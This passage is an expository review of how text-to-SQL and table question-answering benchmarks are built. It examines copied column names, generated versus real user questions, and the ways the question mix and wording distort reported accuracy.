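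| Retriever | NQ-Tables (about 9 words) | OTT-QA (about 22 words) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 18.0 | 24.0 |
| SPLADE | 38.4 | 64.5 |
| BIBERT | 44.5 | 57.1 |

BIBERT leads by 6 points on the search queries in NQ-Tables, and SPLADE leads by 7 on the reworded questions in OTT-QA. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to the details in OTT-QA's longer questions, which make matching individual terms more valuable. The datasets also differ in other ways, including the amount of training data, so length may not fully explain the difference. Still, all three methods did better on OTT-QA, even though it has more than twice as many tables to search, which should make it harder.

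Rewording exaggerates the presence of title words in OTT-QA's questions, but real search queries contain them too, because people generally name their topic and page titles also name it. When Herzig and colleagues gave their retriever only the title and column headers of each table, it still ranked the correct table in the top ten for 74.2% of the Google queries, compared with 76.0% when they included the cells.

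### When several tables hold the answer

OTT-QA counts only one table as correct for each question, the one the question's writer was looking at. Li and colleagues point out that this overlooks other relevant tables. The year of Everest's first ascent, for example, might appear in a list of the highest mountains, a list of Himalayan peaks and a timeline of mountaineering. Any of these would answer the user's question, but a search program would get credit only for returning the table the writer used.

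Rewording a question to make it point to one answer reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Chen and colleagues examined 100 OTT-QA questions and found that 9% could be answered from a single text passage, 18% from two passages and 4% from two tables. They also found pages with many similar tables. One page listing people connected with RMIT University has more than ten, and a retriever can easily choose the wrong one.

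NQ-Tables had a further problem with duplicates, because Natural Questions contains some Wikipedia pages in several versions. Herzig and colleagues merged tables from the same page if they had nearly the same words, the same number of columns and at most two rows' difference in length. This deals with copies of a table, but not with different articles that give the same fact. When they chose tables as wrong examples for training, they discarded any that contained the reference answer. In testing, however, their measure of search quality gave credit only for the reference table. Some of the searches counted as failures therefore probably found a table that gives the right answer.

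One remedy is to have people judge what the search programs return. *Ad Hoc Table Retrieval using Semantic Similarity* (2018) describes an evaluation that pooled the top 20 results from each of five methods and had three judges rate every table. They rated 851 of the 3,120 query-table pairs as relevant. The judges were looking for tables that could help someone compile a new table on a topic, which is a looser standard than answering a question, so the proportion would be lower for question answering. Pooling takes a lot of work, and it misses any table that none of the methods returned. Scoring the final answer takes less work and gives credit for whichever table led to it.

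### Matching words to columns and cells

Once a system has the right table, it has to match the question's words to column names and cell values, which is called schema linking. For the question "Which peaks had people climbed by 1954?", a system must connect "peaks" with the Mountain column and "climbed" with First ascent, then look for years up to 1954. If the question instead asks for "each Mountain with a First ascent before 1955", a program can find the links just by comparing strings.

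How much a question reveals about the query needed to answer it depends partly on who asks. *Improving Generalization in Semantic Parsing by Increasing Natural Language Variation* (2024) contrasts people who know SQL and the database with people who know neither. Those in the first group tend to name the database's contents and spell out the operations, while those in the second just say what they want.

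People who can see a table don't always copy its column names. Pasupat and Liang's system for WikiTableQuestions got 37.0% of the development questions right. It connected phrases with columns and operations by using exact matches between phrases and names, and associations learned from training data, such as the link between "last" and picking the final row. Accuracy fell only to 34.3% without the exact matches, but to 17.6% without the learned associations. For cell values, however, the system generally relied on finding them in the question. A quarter of its errors came from failures to link the question's wording to a cell, for example when the question said "Italian" and the cell said "Italy".

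Text-to-SQL questions seem to stay closer to the schema. Ji and colleagues compared searches that used only column names with searches that also used sample rows. On Spider, adding the rows barely changed recall, from 64.8% to 65.7%. On FeTaQA, it raised recall from 20.8% to 74.1%. They also inspected the text-to-SQL questions and found that these typically resembled the column names closely.

This matters especially for Spider, which tests systems on databases they haven't seen in training. *Spider* (2018) explains that most earlier systems were trained and tested on the same database, so they could do well by memorising query patterns for it. A system tested on Spider can't have learned beforehand that "climbed" refers to a column called First_ascent, so it has to work out the link itself. If the question already says "first ascent", much of the intended difficulty disappears.

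Researchers have tried several ways to test systems on questions that don't copy column names. Suhr, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Unexplored Generalization Challenges for Cross-Database Semantic Parsing*, tested a system that did well on Spider on eight older datasets whose databases were new to it. It did poorly, but those datasets differ from Spider in much more than copied names. *Structure-Grounded Pretraining for Text-to-SQL* (Deng, Awadallah and colleagues, 2021) made a more controlled comparison possible. It introduced Spider-Realistic, a set of Spider questions edited to remove explicit column names. The database and the correct query stay the same, so any change in a system's score must come from the wording.

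KaggleDBQA hid the column names from its annotators so they couldn't copy them. This is closer to how people come up with new questions, but the benchmark has no matching set of questions written with the names visible. The annotators could still borrow words from the column descriptions they saw.

### A Chinese dataset without the copied values

The largest reported drop concerns cell values. Sun, Yang and Liu (2020), in *TableQA*, found that over 97% of the values in WikiSQL's query conditions, and over 95% in Spider's, appear word for word in the question. They built a Chinese dataset, also called TableQA, in which more than 30% of the questions refer to a value in some other way.

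Sun and colleagues' annotators could see the whole table. They built a query by clicking on options, and the software turned it into a template sentence, which they rewrote as two or three colloquial questions. WikiSQL's questions were also rewritten templates, but Sun and colleagues encouraged their annotators to reword the values too. For example, a question about how many games "Penguin" has issued uses a nickname for the company Tencent.

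SQLova, a leading system at the time, chose the right condition value for 95.1% of WikiSQL questions. For TableQA, Sun and colleagues report 46.8% in their paper's summary, but their detailed results list 54.3% in one place and 44.1% in another for what appears to be the same system. The drop is between 41 and 51 points, depending on which figure is right.

Part of the drop was unavoidable because SQLova copied its values from the question, so it could never produce "Tencent" if the question said only "Penguin". If it had failed on 30% of the questions for this reason and kept its 95.1% on the others, it would have scored about 67%. Something else must account for the remaining 12 to 22 points.

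SQLova's accuracy in choosing the column for a condition fell from 93.8% on WikiSQL to 79.4% on TableQA. Several differences between the datasets could explain the drop. TableQA is in Chinese, about 8% of its questions have no answer in the table, and some of its queries return more than one column. Questions and columns may also use different units, as when a question mentions 200K square metres and the column counts in units of ten thousand. Annotators could also leave out the column's name, and ask for the stock price of Salesforce without saying that Salesforce is a company. A general difficulty with Chinese is unlikely to be the main cause, because SQLova's accuracy in choosing which column to return hardly changed, at 96.8% on WikiSQL and 96.1% on TableQA.

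Sun and colleagues also changed SQLova so that it could check the table's cells when choosing a value. This raised its accuracy on values from 44.1% to 49.5%, a small gain considering how many questions required checking the cells.

### Do newer models still depend on the wording?

Current language models don't have SQLova's limitation, because they can write any value. They may well be able to recognize Penguin as a nickname for Tencent, too. The 2020 result is good evidence that WikiSQL hid a weakness in the systems of its time, but it doesn't show how a current model would do.

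*Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL* (Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth, 2025) tested more recent models on reworded questions. The researchers took 1,000 examples from Spider, gave a language model each correct query with its schema, and had it write ten new questions per query. They then compared the tested models' execution accuracy on the new questions with their accuracy on the originals.

| Model | Original questions | Reworded questions |
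|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.4% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% | 42.5% |

Accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points on questions written with the query and schema in view, although Safarzadeh and colleagues had argued that such questions should be easier to translate because they would fit the schema better.

It's hard to say how much of this fall comes from missing column names. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* says that the instructions forbade table and column names in the new questions, but Safarzadeh and colleagues describe their aim as keeping the questions aligned with the schema. Some of the new questions also ask for less than the originals. One original asks for each continent's id, name and number of countries. The new version is "What is the distribution of countries across different continents?" A model that returned only names and counts would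 be answering sensibly, but it would be marked wrong for leaving out the id. The researchers checked the new questions mainly with an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, which could easily miss an omission like this.

Newer models also respond to changes in wording. *SQLStructEval* (2026) tested models on several paraphrases of each of 200 Spider questions, running each version repeatedly to find the query structure the model produced most often. At least one paraphrase changed the most common structure on 180 of the 200 questions for GPT-5-mini, but on only 39 for Gemini-3-Pro.

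A different structure can still be correct. Listing the tables or columns in a different order also changed GPT-5-mini's usual structure on 128 questions and Gemini-3-Pro's on 13. Since the order doesn't affect the question's meaning, many of the changes under paraphrasing may reflect general instability rather than trouble linking words to columns. The gap between the two models is more informative because it suggests that sensitivity to wording varies a lot even among recent models.

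Another way to test the link is to keep the question the same and change the database. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) describes an experiment that stored the same data under several logically equivalent schemas. Current models produced substantially different queries and different final answers across the schemas. Adding a description of the entities in the data and how they relate improved performance considerably. Most benchmarks pair each question with a single schema, so a good score could depend on a chance match between the question's words and the names the database designer chose.

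## What changes when a program produces the question?

In many benchmarks, a program decides what to ask, rather than a person looking at a table. The program assembles a database query at random and turns it into clumsy English, which a person or a language model then rewords. The result may still copy column names, and it may also be a question that nobody would want answered.

### From a random query to a question

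Wang, Berant and Liang (2015), in *Building a Semantic Parser Overnight*, set out a procedure, now known as Overnight, that many later datasets adapted. They wanted to build a parser (a system that turns questions into logical forms) for databases that had no users yet, and so no questions to learn from. On the mountain table, their steps would go like this:

1. The builder writes a plain phrase for each item in the database, such as "first ascent" for the column First_ascent.
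2. A grammar, which is a set of rules for combining the items, produces a logical form such as "mountains with First_ascent < 1955".
3. The same rules produce a stilted sentence with the same meaning: "mountain whose first ascent is smaller than 1955".
4. A crowd worker rewrites the sentence, perhaps as "Which mountains had people climbed before 1955?"
5. The database runs the logical form and returns Everest and K2.

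Nobody has to find the answer by hand, and the workers, who took 28 seconds on average to rewrite a sentence, don't need to know a query language. Wang and colleagues collected 12,602 examples on seven subjects, including calendars, restaurants and basketball. In the 24 hours before their submission deadline, they built an eighth parser, for recipes, which got 70.8% of its test questions right.

Besides speed, the main advantage that "Building a Semantic Parser Overnight" claims for generating questions from a grammar is completeness, because a grammar can produce examples of every operation the parser is supposed to handle. WebQuestions, which came from Google's search suggestions, had no questions with numeric answers, so a parser trained on it would never learn to give one. But crowd workers introduce errors when they rewrite the generated questions. In a hand check of 20 examples per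 subject, 17% of the rewritten questions were inaccurate, including one in which a three-star restaurant became a hotel.

WikiSQL applies a similar procedure to 24,241 Wikipedia tables. *Seq2SQL* (Zhong, Xiong and Socher, 2017) describes how a program wrote six random queries for each table. Each query returned a column, its count or, if the column was numeric, its maximum or minimum. The conditions compared other columns with values from the table or, for numeric columns, with any value in the column's range. The program kept only queries that returned something, and it removed any condition that didn't affect the result. That last step would have removed the redundant height condition from the earlier question about mountains over 8,500 metres.

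A worker then saw the first four rows of the table and rewrote a template version of the query. Two other workers compared the new question with the template, and Zhong and colleagues kept the question if at least one of them judged it correct. They also required an edit distance of more than ten, meaning more than ten single-character changes to turn the template into the question. A worker could meet this requirement by putting "Can you tell me" in front of the template, so it is a weak safeguard against copying. WikiSQL includes a question about how many "tournament venues (city)" there are.

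Random queries also reach parts of a database that people might ignore. Deriu, Mlynchyk and colleagues (2020), in *A Methodology for Creating Question Answering Corpora Using Inverse Data Annotation*, argue that people who choose their own questions tend to stay within a narrow range. They sampled random queries for five databases and had 22 engineers write the questions. The engineers spent 98 seconds per question, compared with about 360 for Spider, whose annotators also had to write the SQL. Another engineer then corrected each question and matched its words to the query, which added 101 seconds.

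The program's queries used 54% of the columns in the five databases, only slightly more than the 50% that Spider's queries use in its databases of more than five tables. The program also produced some nonsensical requests, such as for the average year, which the engineers had to change or skip.

### What people ask and how they word it

Herzig and Berant (2019), in *Don't paraphrase, detect! Rapid and Effective Data Collection for Semantic Parsing*, analysed why parsers trained on such data do badly on real questions. If *z* is the logical form and *x* is the wording, the probability of meeting a particular pair is

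p(*x*, *z*) = p(*z*) p(*x* | *z*)

The first factor, p(*z*), is how often people want to know *z*. The second, p(*x* | *z*), is how often people who want to know *z* word the question as *x*. A dataset can get either factor wrong. If it is full of questions about mountains that are not in Nepal, but users hardly ever exclude a country, p(*z*) is wrong. If users type "when was everest first climbed" and the dataset has "What is the first ascent of the mountain Everest?", the request is the same but p(*x* | *z*) is wrong.

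Herzig and Berant applied the Overnight procedure to two older datasets, GeoQuery (on US geography) and Scholar (on academic papers), and treated the original questions as the real ones. The operations in the generated questions turned out to be very different:

| Operation | Example | GeoQuery, real | GeoQuery, generated | Scholar, real | Scholar, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "state with no rivers" | 1% | 55% | 1% | 57% |
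| Two conditions at once | "2019 parsing papers" | 19% | 80% | 42% | 78% |
| Finding the largest or latest | "the longest river" | 27% | 14% | 18% | 8% |
| Counting | "number of papers published by" | 10% | 2% | 16% | 2% |

The way the grammar works probably explains the first two rows. It produces every combination up to a certain size, and there are many more pairs of conditions than single conditions (ten conditions make 45 pairs). Most conditions also come in a plain and a negated version. If both conditions in a pair can be negated, three of the four possible versions contain a negation. The grammar has no information about which combinations people use, so it weights them all equally.

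Herzig and Berant looked at a random sample of 100 generated questions for GeoQuery and judged 31 of them unlikely to come from a user. An odd example from Scholar is a request for the sum of the publication years of all papers on semantic parsing. A type check can't catch this, because years are numbers and a program can add them.

The generated set also left out some kinds of questions that people had asked. When the set was limited to what was affordable to paraphrase, the grammar covered the structures of 77% of the real GeoQuery questions and 64% of the Scholar ones. A parser trained on the generated GeoQuery data got 78.7% of the covered questions right but only 10.7% of the others. For Scholar, the figures were 65.6% and 5.2%. The uncovered questions were probably harder anyway, since they tend to be longer, but a gap of at least 60 points suggests that the parser had learned little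 about structures it hadn't seen. Allowing larger combinations would raise coverage to about 95%, but it would require paraphrasing 650,000 sentences for Scholar and two million for GeoQuery.

To isolate the effect of wording, Herzig and Berant started from the logical forms of the real questions, so the distribution of logical forms, p(*z*), matched exactly. They rendered these forms in the grammar's stilted English and had 12 graduate students rewrite them, with instructions to depart clearly from the original phrasing. They then trained one parser on the real wording and another on the students' versions, and tested both on real questions. The parser trained on the real wording scored 86.3% on GeoQuery and 83.4% on Scholar. The one trained on the students' versions scored 77.7% and 73.5%, about 9 points lower on average.

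The rewritten questions were correct, but they kept traces of the grammar's stilted wording. For example, "river that traverses california and that has the largest length" became a question beginning "What river that traverses California", while the real question was "What is the longest river in California?" With an older method of representing words, the losses were 13 and 11 points, so the loss from unfamiliar wording depends on the underlying language model. It may well be smaller for current models.

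With crowd workers and logical forms chosen by the grammar, accuracy on real questions was 61.9% for GeoQuery and 40.8% for Scholar, an average of 51.3%. Training on the real questions gave an average of 84.9%. Wording explains 9 points of the loss of about 33. Most of the other 24 presumably come from what the questions asked, though some may come from using crowd workers, who were probably less careful than the graduate students.

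One remedy, GrAnno, starts with real questions that don't yet have a logical form. A program generates about 350,000 stilted sentences and finds the five that seem closest to each real question. A crowd worker picks the one with the same meaning, or none. The program learns from these choices and tries again with the remaining questions. Since workers only have to recognise a paraphrase, each question keeps the user's exact wording, and the mix of requests stays close to the real one.

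The workers matched 89% of the real questions this way, and a parser trained on the result averaged 70.6%. The method cost $155, compared with $515 for the paraphrases. It can't fully replace expert labelling, because workers sometimes chose a sentence with a different meaning, and the grammar had no match for about a tenth of the questions. It also requires a supply of real questions, which Wang and colleagues didn't have.

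### From training data to test scores

All of these accuracies come from tests on real questions. Herzig and Berant measured how much generated questions harm a parser that learns from them, which is different from how much they distort a test. The decomposition applies to tests too, however. If *a*(*x*, *z*) is the system's chance of answering correctly, its expected score is

score = Σ p(*z*) p(*x* | *z*) *a*(*x*, *z*)

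where the sum runs over all pairs of wording and logical form. The system contributes only *a*. The benchmark's builders determine the rest, so they can change the score without any change in the system.

Suppose that system A gets 90% of ordinary questions right but only 40% of negated ones, while system B gets 80% and 70%. If 55% of the questions are negated, A scores 0.45 × 90 + 0.55 × 40 = 62.5%. If 1% are negated, it scores 0.99 × 90 + 0.01 × 40 = 89.5%. The accuracies are invented, but both percentages of negated questions are GeoQuery's.

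| | Ordinary questions | Negated questions | Score at the generated mix | Score at the real mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 40% | 62.5% | 89.5% |
| System B | 80% | 70% | 74.5% | 79.9% |

System B scores 12 points higher than the other system on the generated mix of questions, but almost 10 points lower on the real mix. Someone who used the generated benchmark to choose a system for geography questions would pick the wrong one, even if every question in the benchmark were clear and every answer correct.

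The generated mix is still better for testing whether a system can handle negation. A thousand questions at the real mix would include about ten negated ones, and the margin of error on A's 40% would be some 30 points either way. At the generated mix there would be 550, and the margin would be about 4 points. A sensible approach is to generate plenty of questions of each kind, report the accuracy for each kind, and weight the results by how often people ask each kind.

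*A Demonstration of SQLyzr* (Abedini and Özsu, 2026) presents a tool that works this way. It sorts about 21,000 questions from Spider, BIRD (another large text-to-SQL benchmark) and BEAVER into 36 types by the structure of their SQL. It reports scores for each type and can select questions so that the types occur as often as they do in SQLShare, a collection of queries that people ran on an online database service. This adjusts p(*z*) but not the questions' wording. SQLShare's users wrote their own SQL, so the mix may not match the needs of people who can't write SQL.

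Reweighting also assumes that a system answers the benchmark's negated questions as well as it answers users' negated questions, which may be shorter or vaguer. And it can't correct for a question type that is missing from the benchmark. In Scholar, 6% of the real questions combined three conditions, but none of the generated ones did.

Herzig and Berant mention that all their parsers got more than 80% right on held-out questions of the kind they had trained on. The parsers trained on Overnight data would therefore have scored above 80% on a generated test, but they averaged 51.3% on real questions.

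Wang and colleagues' calendar parser scored 74.4% on held-out paraphrases. They then asked crowd workers to make up calendar queries freely and got 181 usable ones, but their grammar could express only 52% of them. It couldn't express the 20% that used relative times, as in "What time is my next meeting?", or the 14% that needed a property or a person it lacked, such as a meeting's agenda. The parser scored 46.3% on the 95 queries that the grammar could express. If the other 86 count as failures, it answered about 24% of the 181 queries correctly.

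These parsers had all learned from generated questions, so they had practice with the style of the generated test. A language model without this practice might show a smaller gap, or might even do worse on the generated questions because they are more contorted. We can only infer the size and direction of the gap for such models. The 9 points for wording measure what a parser fails to learn from paraphrases, so they don't carry over to tests at all.

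The mix still matters when recent models are trained on one dataset and tested on another. *FALCON* (2026) presents a generator whose queries are mostly more complex than Spider's. Models trained on Spider do poorly on the generated questions, and models trained on the generated questions do less well on easier ones. The paper plausibly attributes this to the difference in complexity, but the two datasets also differ in how their questions were produced.

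### Questions built for depth

In current pipelines, a language model usually rewords the questions and often writes the queries too. The reworded questions are somewhat less stiff but harder to keep true to the query. *RingSQL* (2026) reports that template questions score lowest for fluency and variety, while questions that a language model writes directly from SQL become less accurate as the queries get more complex. Its accuracy measure compares each question with a template version, so it may favour *RingSQL*'s own method, which combines templates with a model.

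Checking questions for accuracy can bring back the copying of column names. *FALCON* trains a model to judge how well a question fits its query. Sixty per cent of the score it is trained on depends on whether the question mentions the query's tables, columns and values. The model may well rate "What is the First ascent of the Mountain Everest?" higher than the same question worded as someone would really ask it.

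Park, Kim and Han (2026) built *SPARTA*, a benchmark for answering questions from tables and text together. They use a program to produce the questions because they want ones that people find hard to write. In HybridQA and OTT-QA, older benchmarks of this kind, tables average about 15 rows, and only 1.1% of questions require a calculation over several rows, such as a count or an average. Park and colleagues argue that real questions often need such calculations, though they give no usage figures. They wanted tables with thousands of rows, questions that take several steps to answer, and answers that come from running a query.

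They first put facts from the texts into database tables so that SQL could query them. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then wrote a small query, ran it, and wrapped another query around the result. When a query returned nothing, a tool identified the condition that had eliminated every row, and the model rewrote that condition, in one example lowering a salary threshold from 800,000 to 600,000. Finally, a model turned the SQL into English, and three computer science graduate students checked and corrected the questions. Checking 3,300 questions took 1,493 minutes, compared with roughly 6,600 minutes to write as many for HybridQA.

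Systems had much lower F1 scores on SPARTA than on the older benchmarks. In the first two rows of the table, the systems received the right tables and passages, and in the last two they had to find them.

| System | Older benchmark | SPARTA |
|---|---|---|
| ODYSSEY with GPT-5 | 69.5 (HybridQA) | 35.6 |
| HProPro with GPT-5 | 70.5 (HybridQA) | 40.4 |
| HELIOS search with a fine-tuned reader | 65.2 (OTT-QA) | 11.6 |
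| HELIOS search with HProPro and GPT-5 | 56.0 (OTT-QA) | 22.6 |

These falls of 30 points or more may not be due to deeper reasoning alone, because several other things changed as well. On SPARTA's medical questions, whose tables have at most 200 rows, ODYSSEY scored 54.2. On the basketball and film questions, whose tables mostly have thousands of rows, it scored 28.4 and 24.2. Table size therefore seems to matter a great deal for this system. HProPro, which writes programs to process the tables, did best on the film questions. Neither system was designed for questions that connect several tables, so Park and colleagues also had to adapt both.

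Comparisons within SPARTA are better evidence about nesting depth. When the number of nested levels rose from one to three, both systems' scores fell by about half. HProPro scored 28.7 on questions with a negation, compared with 40.4 overall. A generator that controls the structure of its queries is well suited to identifying which structures cause difficulty.

The overall average is harder to interpret because it depends on the mix of questions the designers chose. They made 45.5% of the questions from queries without nesting and 9.1% from each of six nested shapes. Half of the questions involve a calculation over several rows. If users rarely ask for three nested levels, the average understates how well the systems would serve them, and estimating by how much would require data on what users ask.

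Wording seems to have little to do with the low scores. When annotators rephrased 100 of the questions, HProPro's score went from 45.2 to 45.0. But the annotators had to keep each question's meaning and answer, so their versions presumably spelled out every condition too. The test doesn't cover the shorter, less exact requests that a user might make.

### Do the realism checks show realism?

Park and colleagues tried to measure how realistic their queries were. GPT-4o and three outside graduate students who knew SQL rated them from 1 to 5 on whether a typical person would be curious about the answer, how clear the request was, and how natural it was overall. The students rated the queries' overall naturalness higher than that of a baseline that filled templates with random columns and values, by 117.8% for nested queries and 36.7% for queries without nesting.

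This shows that the method beats random templates, which is a low bar. On a five-point scale, a rating can be more than double the baseline's only if the baseline scored below 2.5. The raters saw no questions from actual users, so the ratings don't show how far the best queries fall short of those. The raters also knew SQL, so they might find a nested query more natural than a basketball fan would.

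Some of the questions suggest that the gap is large. The answer to one is the most points that a player scored in a game with more than five rebounds and more than five steals. The player must weigh less than 180 pounds, and there must be no record that he is a centre taller than 90 inches, born after 1970 and drafted ninth overall. Ninety inches is seven and a half feet, and a man that tall would hardly weigh less than 180 pounds, so the last requirement excludes practically nobody. WikiSQL's simple rule of removing conditions that don't affect the result was meant to prevent this. SPARTA's repair step looks for conditions that exclude too much, so it doesn't catch a condition that excludes nothing.

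*OrQA* (Malaguti, Mozzillo and Simonini, 2025) is meant to test whether systems can find and combine government data. Its pipeline downloads tables from the British and Canadian open data sites and looks for pairs with overlapping columns. A group of language models scores each pair from 0 to 10 for how meaningfully the tables are related, and pairs that score at least 8 are kept. One model then writes an SQL query for the tables, another writes the question, and reviewer models can send either back for changes.

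Malaguti and colleagues chose this approach because employing people is slow and expensive, and because existing benchmarks rely on small web tables or on databases supplied in advance. Of their 1,000 questions, 284 involve two tables. As with SPARTA, the designers chose the mix of questions. Their pipeline requests each difficulty level by name, so the levels are almost evenly split, with 312 simple, 369 moderate and 319 challenging queries.

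The instructions to the question-writing model show how hard it is to imitate a user who hasn't seen the data. They tell the model to pretend to be someone searching an open data site, and they forbid table names, column names and words such as "records". These are sensible precautions against copying, but the model also sees the SQL query and sample rows, and its question must reflect every clause of the query. The question must also include keywords and the name of the organisation that published the data. A resident who wants to know how much a tax credit cost may not know which department publishes the figure. Naming the department helps a search program find the table, much as the added page titles did in OTT-QA.

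The paper's summary describes a representative sample of the dataset as human-validated, but the check that Malaguti and colleagues report is of the table pairs. People scored 100 British pairs for relatedness, and their scores differed from the models' by only 0.43 points on average. This reasonably supports the table-selection step, but the raters didn't judge whether anyone would ask the questions.

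Even a query that runs may not give a sensible answer. One of OrQA's example queries adds up the cost of tax measures and counts every "n.a." entry as zero, so a measure with no available figure would appear to cost nothing.

A convincing check would combine generated questions with real ones about the same data and see whether people can tell them apart. This would mainly test the wording and the oddest requests. To test whether the benchmark contains realistic proportions of each kind of request, one would have to compare how often each kind occurs in the benchmark and in a log of real use, as Herzig and Berant did for negation.

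### Which benchmarks start from the query

Most well-known text-to-SQL benchmarks fall into one group or the other. The table follows the classification by Dörschner and colleagues, with a few additions. ATIS, which Deriu and colleagues describe, consists of users' questions about booking flights. SParC has sequences of related questions, and CoSQL has conversations in which a person acts as the system. Spider 2.0, a successor to Spider, draws on business databases, and Ambrosia tests systems on ambiguous questions.

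| Direction | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Query first, then question | WikiSQL, Spider 2.0 (its "lite" and "snow" versions), BEAVER, Ambrosia, LOCuST, OrQA |
| Question first, then query | ATIS, GeoQuery, BIRD, KaggleDBQA, SParC, CoSQL |
| Both together | Spider |

SPARTA also starts from SQL, although the systems that take its test don't have to produce any.

Dörschner and colleagues point out that starting from the query leaves almost no ambiguity, because the question describes that specific query. Ambrosia is an exception, but its makers defined the types of ambiguity in advance. CoSQL starts from the question, and its conversations include unplanned requests that are unclear or that SQL can't express.

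Whether a benchmark starts from SQL or from questions doesn't determine how realistic it is, because the two factors in the decomposition can come from different sources. BEAVER's logged queries start from SQL, but their p(*z*) is real because people actually ran them. KaggleDBQA starts from questions, yet its p(*z*) is only the annotators' guess.

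## What do people ask when they cannot see the data?

To judge how realistic a benchmark is, researchers need questions from people who want information from a database but haven't seen its tables. Such questions are scarce, but Dörschner and colleagues collected 887 by giving 80 students problems to solve instead of queries to put into words.

### Problems instead of queries

The students were taking a university course on information management. Each read a rough description of one of two databases, which covered either a company's employees or scientific publications. The description of the publications database listed titles, years, journals, authors, citations and keywords, but didn't show how the tables were organised. The students then read a scenario, such as having to choose an author to collaborate with, and wrote up to ten questions that would help. Each database had three scenarios,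 and students typically wrote two questions per scenario.

The questions averaged 9.7 words, somewhat fewer than in Spider or BIRD, and most had a simple structure. Even a short question, such as a request for the five departments with the least diversity, can require a complicated query. About 17.5% of the questions were ungrammatical, not counting punctuation and most capitalisation errors. Most of these had spelling or grammar mistakes, but 35 were so badly formed that their meaning was hard to work out.

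Dörschner and colleagues then checked whether each question could be translated into SQL. They called a question ambiguous if several queries with different meanings would be acceptable translations, and invalid if no query on that database could answer it. Of the questions, 321 (36%) had a single clear translation, 434 (49%) were ambiguous and 132 (15%) were invalid.

Learning SQL made no visible difference to the share of questions with a clear translation, which was 36.5% at the start of the semester and 35.6% after the lectures on databases and SQL.

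### Ambiguous and unanswerable questions

The table shows the eight commonest problems, with examples that the researchers translated from German. One question can have several problems.

| Problem | Example | What stands in the way | Questions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing context | "Which journal has publications that match my keywords?" | The database has no record of the user's keywords | 166 |
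| Undefined columns | "Which publications were released in 2025?" | The user may want only titles, or journals as well | 139 |
| Unclear filter | "How many old and new employees are there (date of hire)?" | No date separates old from new | 137 |
| Data that isn't there | "Which author has the best average reader rating?" | The database has no ratings | 111 |
| Abstract concept | "Which journals are scientific?" | "Scientific" needs a definition | 45 |
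| Unsupported request | "What is my personal worth?" | A query can't make this judgement | 35 |
| Undefined calculation | "What are the five top paid departments?" | This could mean total or average pay | 32 |
| Unclear intent | "The number of which in publications cited publication is the highest?" | Even the general aim is unclear | 30 |

The 36% depends on a strict standard of clarity. If someone asks which publications came out in 2025, a list of titles with their journals would probably do, whatever columns the user had in mind. Counting every question with undefined columns as clear would raise the share to at most 52%. Dörschner and colleagues acknowledge that missing context is partly a product of the survey, because a real system might know who is logged in or what the user asked before. Counting questions with missing context as clear too would raise the upper limit to 71%. The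 true figures would be lower, since some of these questions have other problems.

Benchmarks designed to test ambiguity, such as Ambrosia and AmbiQT, concentrate on words that can refer to more than one part of the schema, as "sources" could mean publications or journals. Only three of the students' 887 questions had this problem. But the study's two databases had only six or seven tables each, and the problem may well be more common in company databases, where many columns have similar names.

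### The words in the description

The students couldn't see the schema, but they still mostly used the words in the database descriptions. Dörschner and colleagues found 1,558 references to the main things in the databases, such as authors and departments, and compared them with the words in the descriptions. The description of the company database called a manager "Führungskraft", although "Manager" or "Abteilungsleiter" would be more usual in everyday German. Forms of "Führungskraft" made up 84.9% of the references to managers. For the other things they examined, the description's word made up at least 60% of the references.

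In benchmarks like KaggleDBQA, annotators who see descriptions instead of column names may copy the descriptions' wording into their questions. A system would then have to connect that wording to the schema, which is harder than matching identical names but easier than handling every word a user might choose.

Dörschner and colleagues recommend dividing annotators into groups and giving each group a different description of the database. Annotators would still borrow words from the description they read, but the words would differ between groups, so the wording of the questions should vary more. This wouldn't show how often people would use each word if they had read no description.

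### How far the students' questions generalise

About two thirds of the first-round participants already had some knowledge of databases and SQL. They were not typical business users, and the study provides little evidence about people with no such knowledge. The scenarios may also have encouraged vague questions, because someone wondering which department to join hasn't decided what matters in the way that an accountant who needs last month's total usually has. German also writes many compound nouns as one word, which makes questions look shorter than their English equivalents.

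The study had no working system, so nobody could see a poor answer and reword the question. The labels also rest largely on one person's judgement, because the first author proposed the categories and the rest of the team reviewed samples. The study is good evidence that people leave out details a query needs, but a company should check the percentages before applying them to its own users.

Its main recommendation is to collect questions first and write the SQL afterwards, because questions that describe a finished query lack this vagueness.

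### Questions from actual use

Public logs avoid the survey's artificial setting. *Text-to-SQL in the Wild* (Hazoom, Malik and Bogin, 2021) introduces SEDE, a dataset built from a site where anyone can run SQL on the data of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Users can save a query with a title, and these titles serve as the questions in SEDE. Filtering reduced 1.6 million log entries to about 12,000 pairs of titles and queries.

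They then examined 100 pairs by hand and found that in 87 the query contained something that the title left out or expressed ambiguously, compared with 14 for Spider. One title refers to questions that attract "bad answers" without defining "bad". Some queries also exclude a special "Community" account that would distort the vote counts, which an outsider would probably not think to mention.

SEDE's users knew SQL and could see the schema, so knowing a database doesn't guarantee explicit wording. But they were writing titles for their own queries, and a title can be brief when the query is right below it. Only 15 of 100 flight questions in ATIS were this vague, perhaps because people already know which details a flight search needs.

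*Evaluating the Data Model Robustness of Text-to-SQL Systems* (Fürst, Kosten and colleagues, 2024) describes a live system for querying a database of football World Cup results. It was put online around the 2022 tournament, and several hundred people asked it roughly 6,000 questions. Some questions were ambiguous, unanswerable or unrelated to football, and many misspelled players' names. Users rarely used the database's terms "home team" and "away team". They used expressions like "second place" or "lost in the final" about three times as often as "runner-up".

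The system produced a query for 89% of the questions, but users gave 949 of its results a thumbs down and 174 a thumbs up. People may be more inclined to rate a bad answer than a good one, so these ratings don't measure accuracy. To measure accuracy, Fürst and colleagues wrote correct queries for 400 questions and tested several models on 100 of them. The best accuracy was 41%, while the leading system on Spider at the time had 91.2%.

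The mix of questions in FootballDB differs from what users asked. The researchers removed unrelated questions and those in other languages, and they avoided near-duplicates, such as the same question about the winners in 2014 and 2018, which are often easy. Depending on the database design, 36 to 52 of the 100 test questions were in the hardest of four categories, where the best accuracy was slightly above 20%, compared with up to 77% in the easiest. The 41% therefore probably understates how often these models would have satisfied the site's users.

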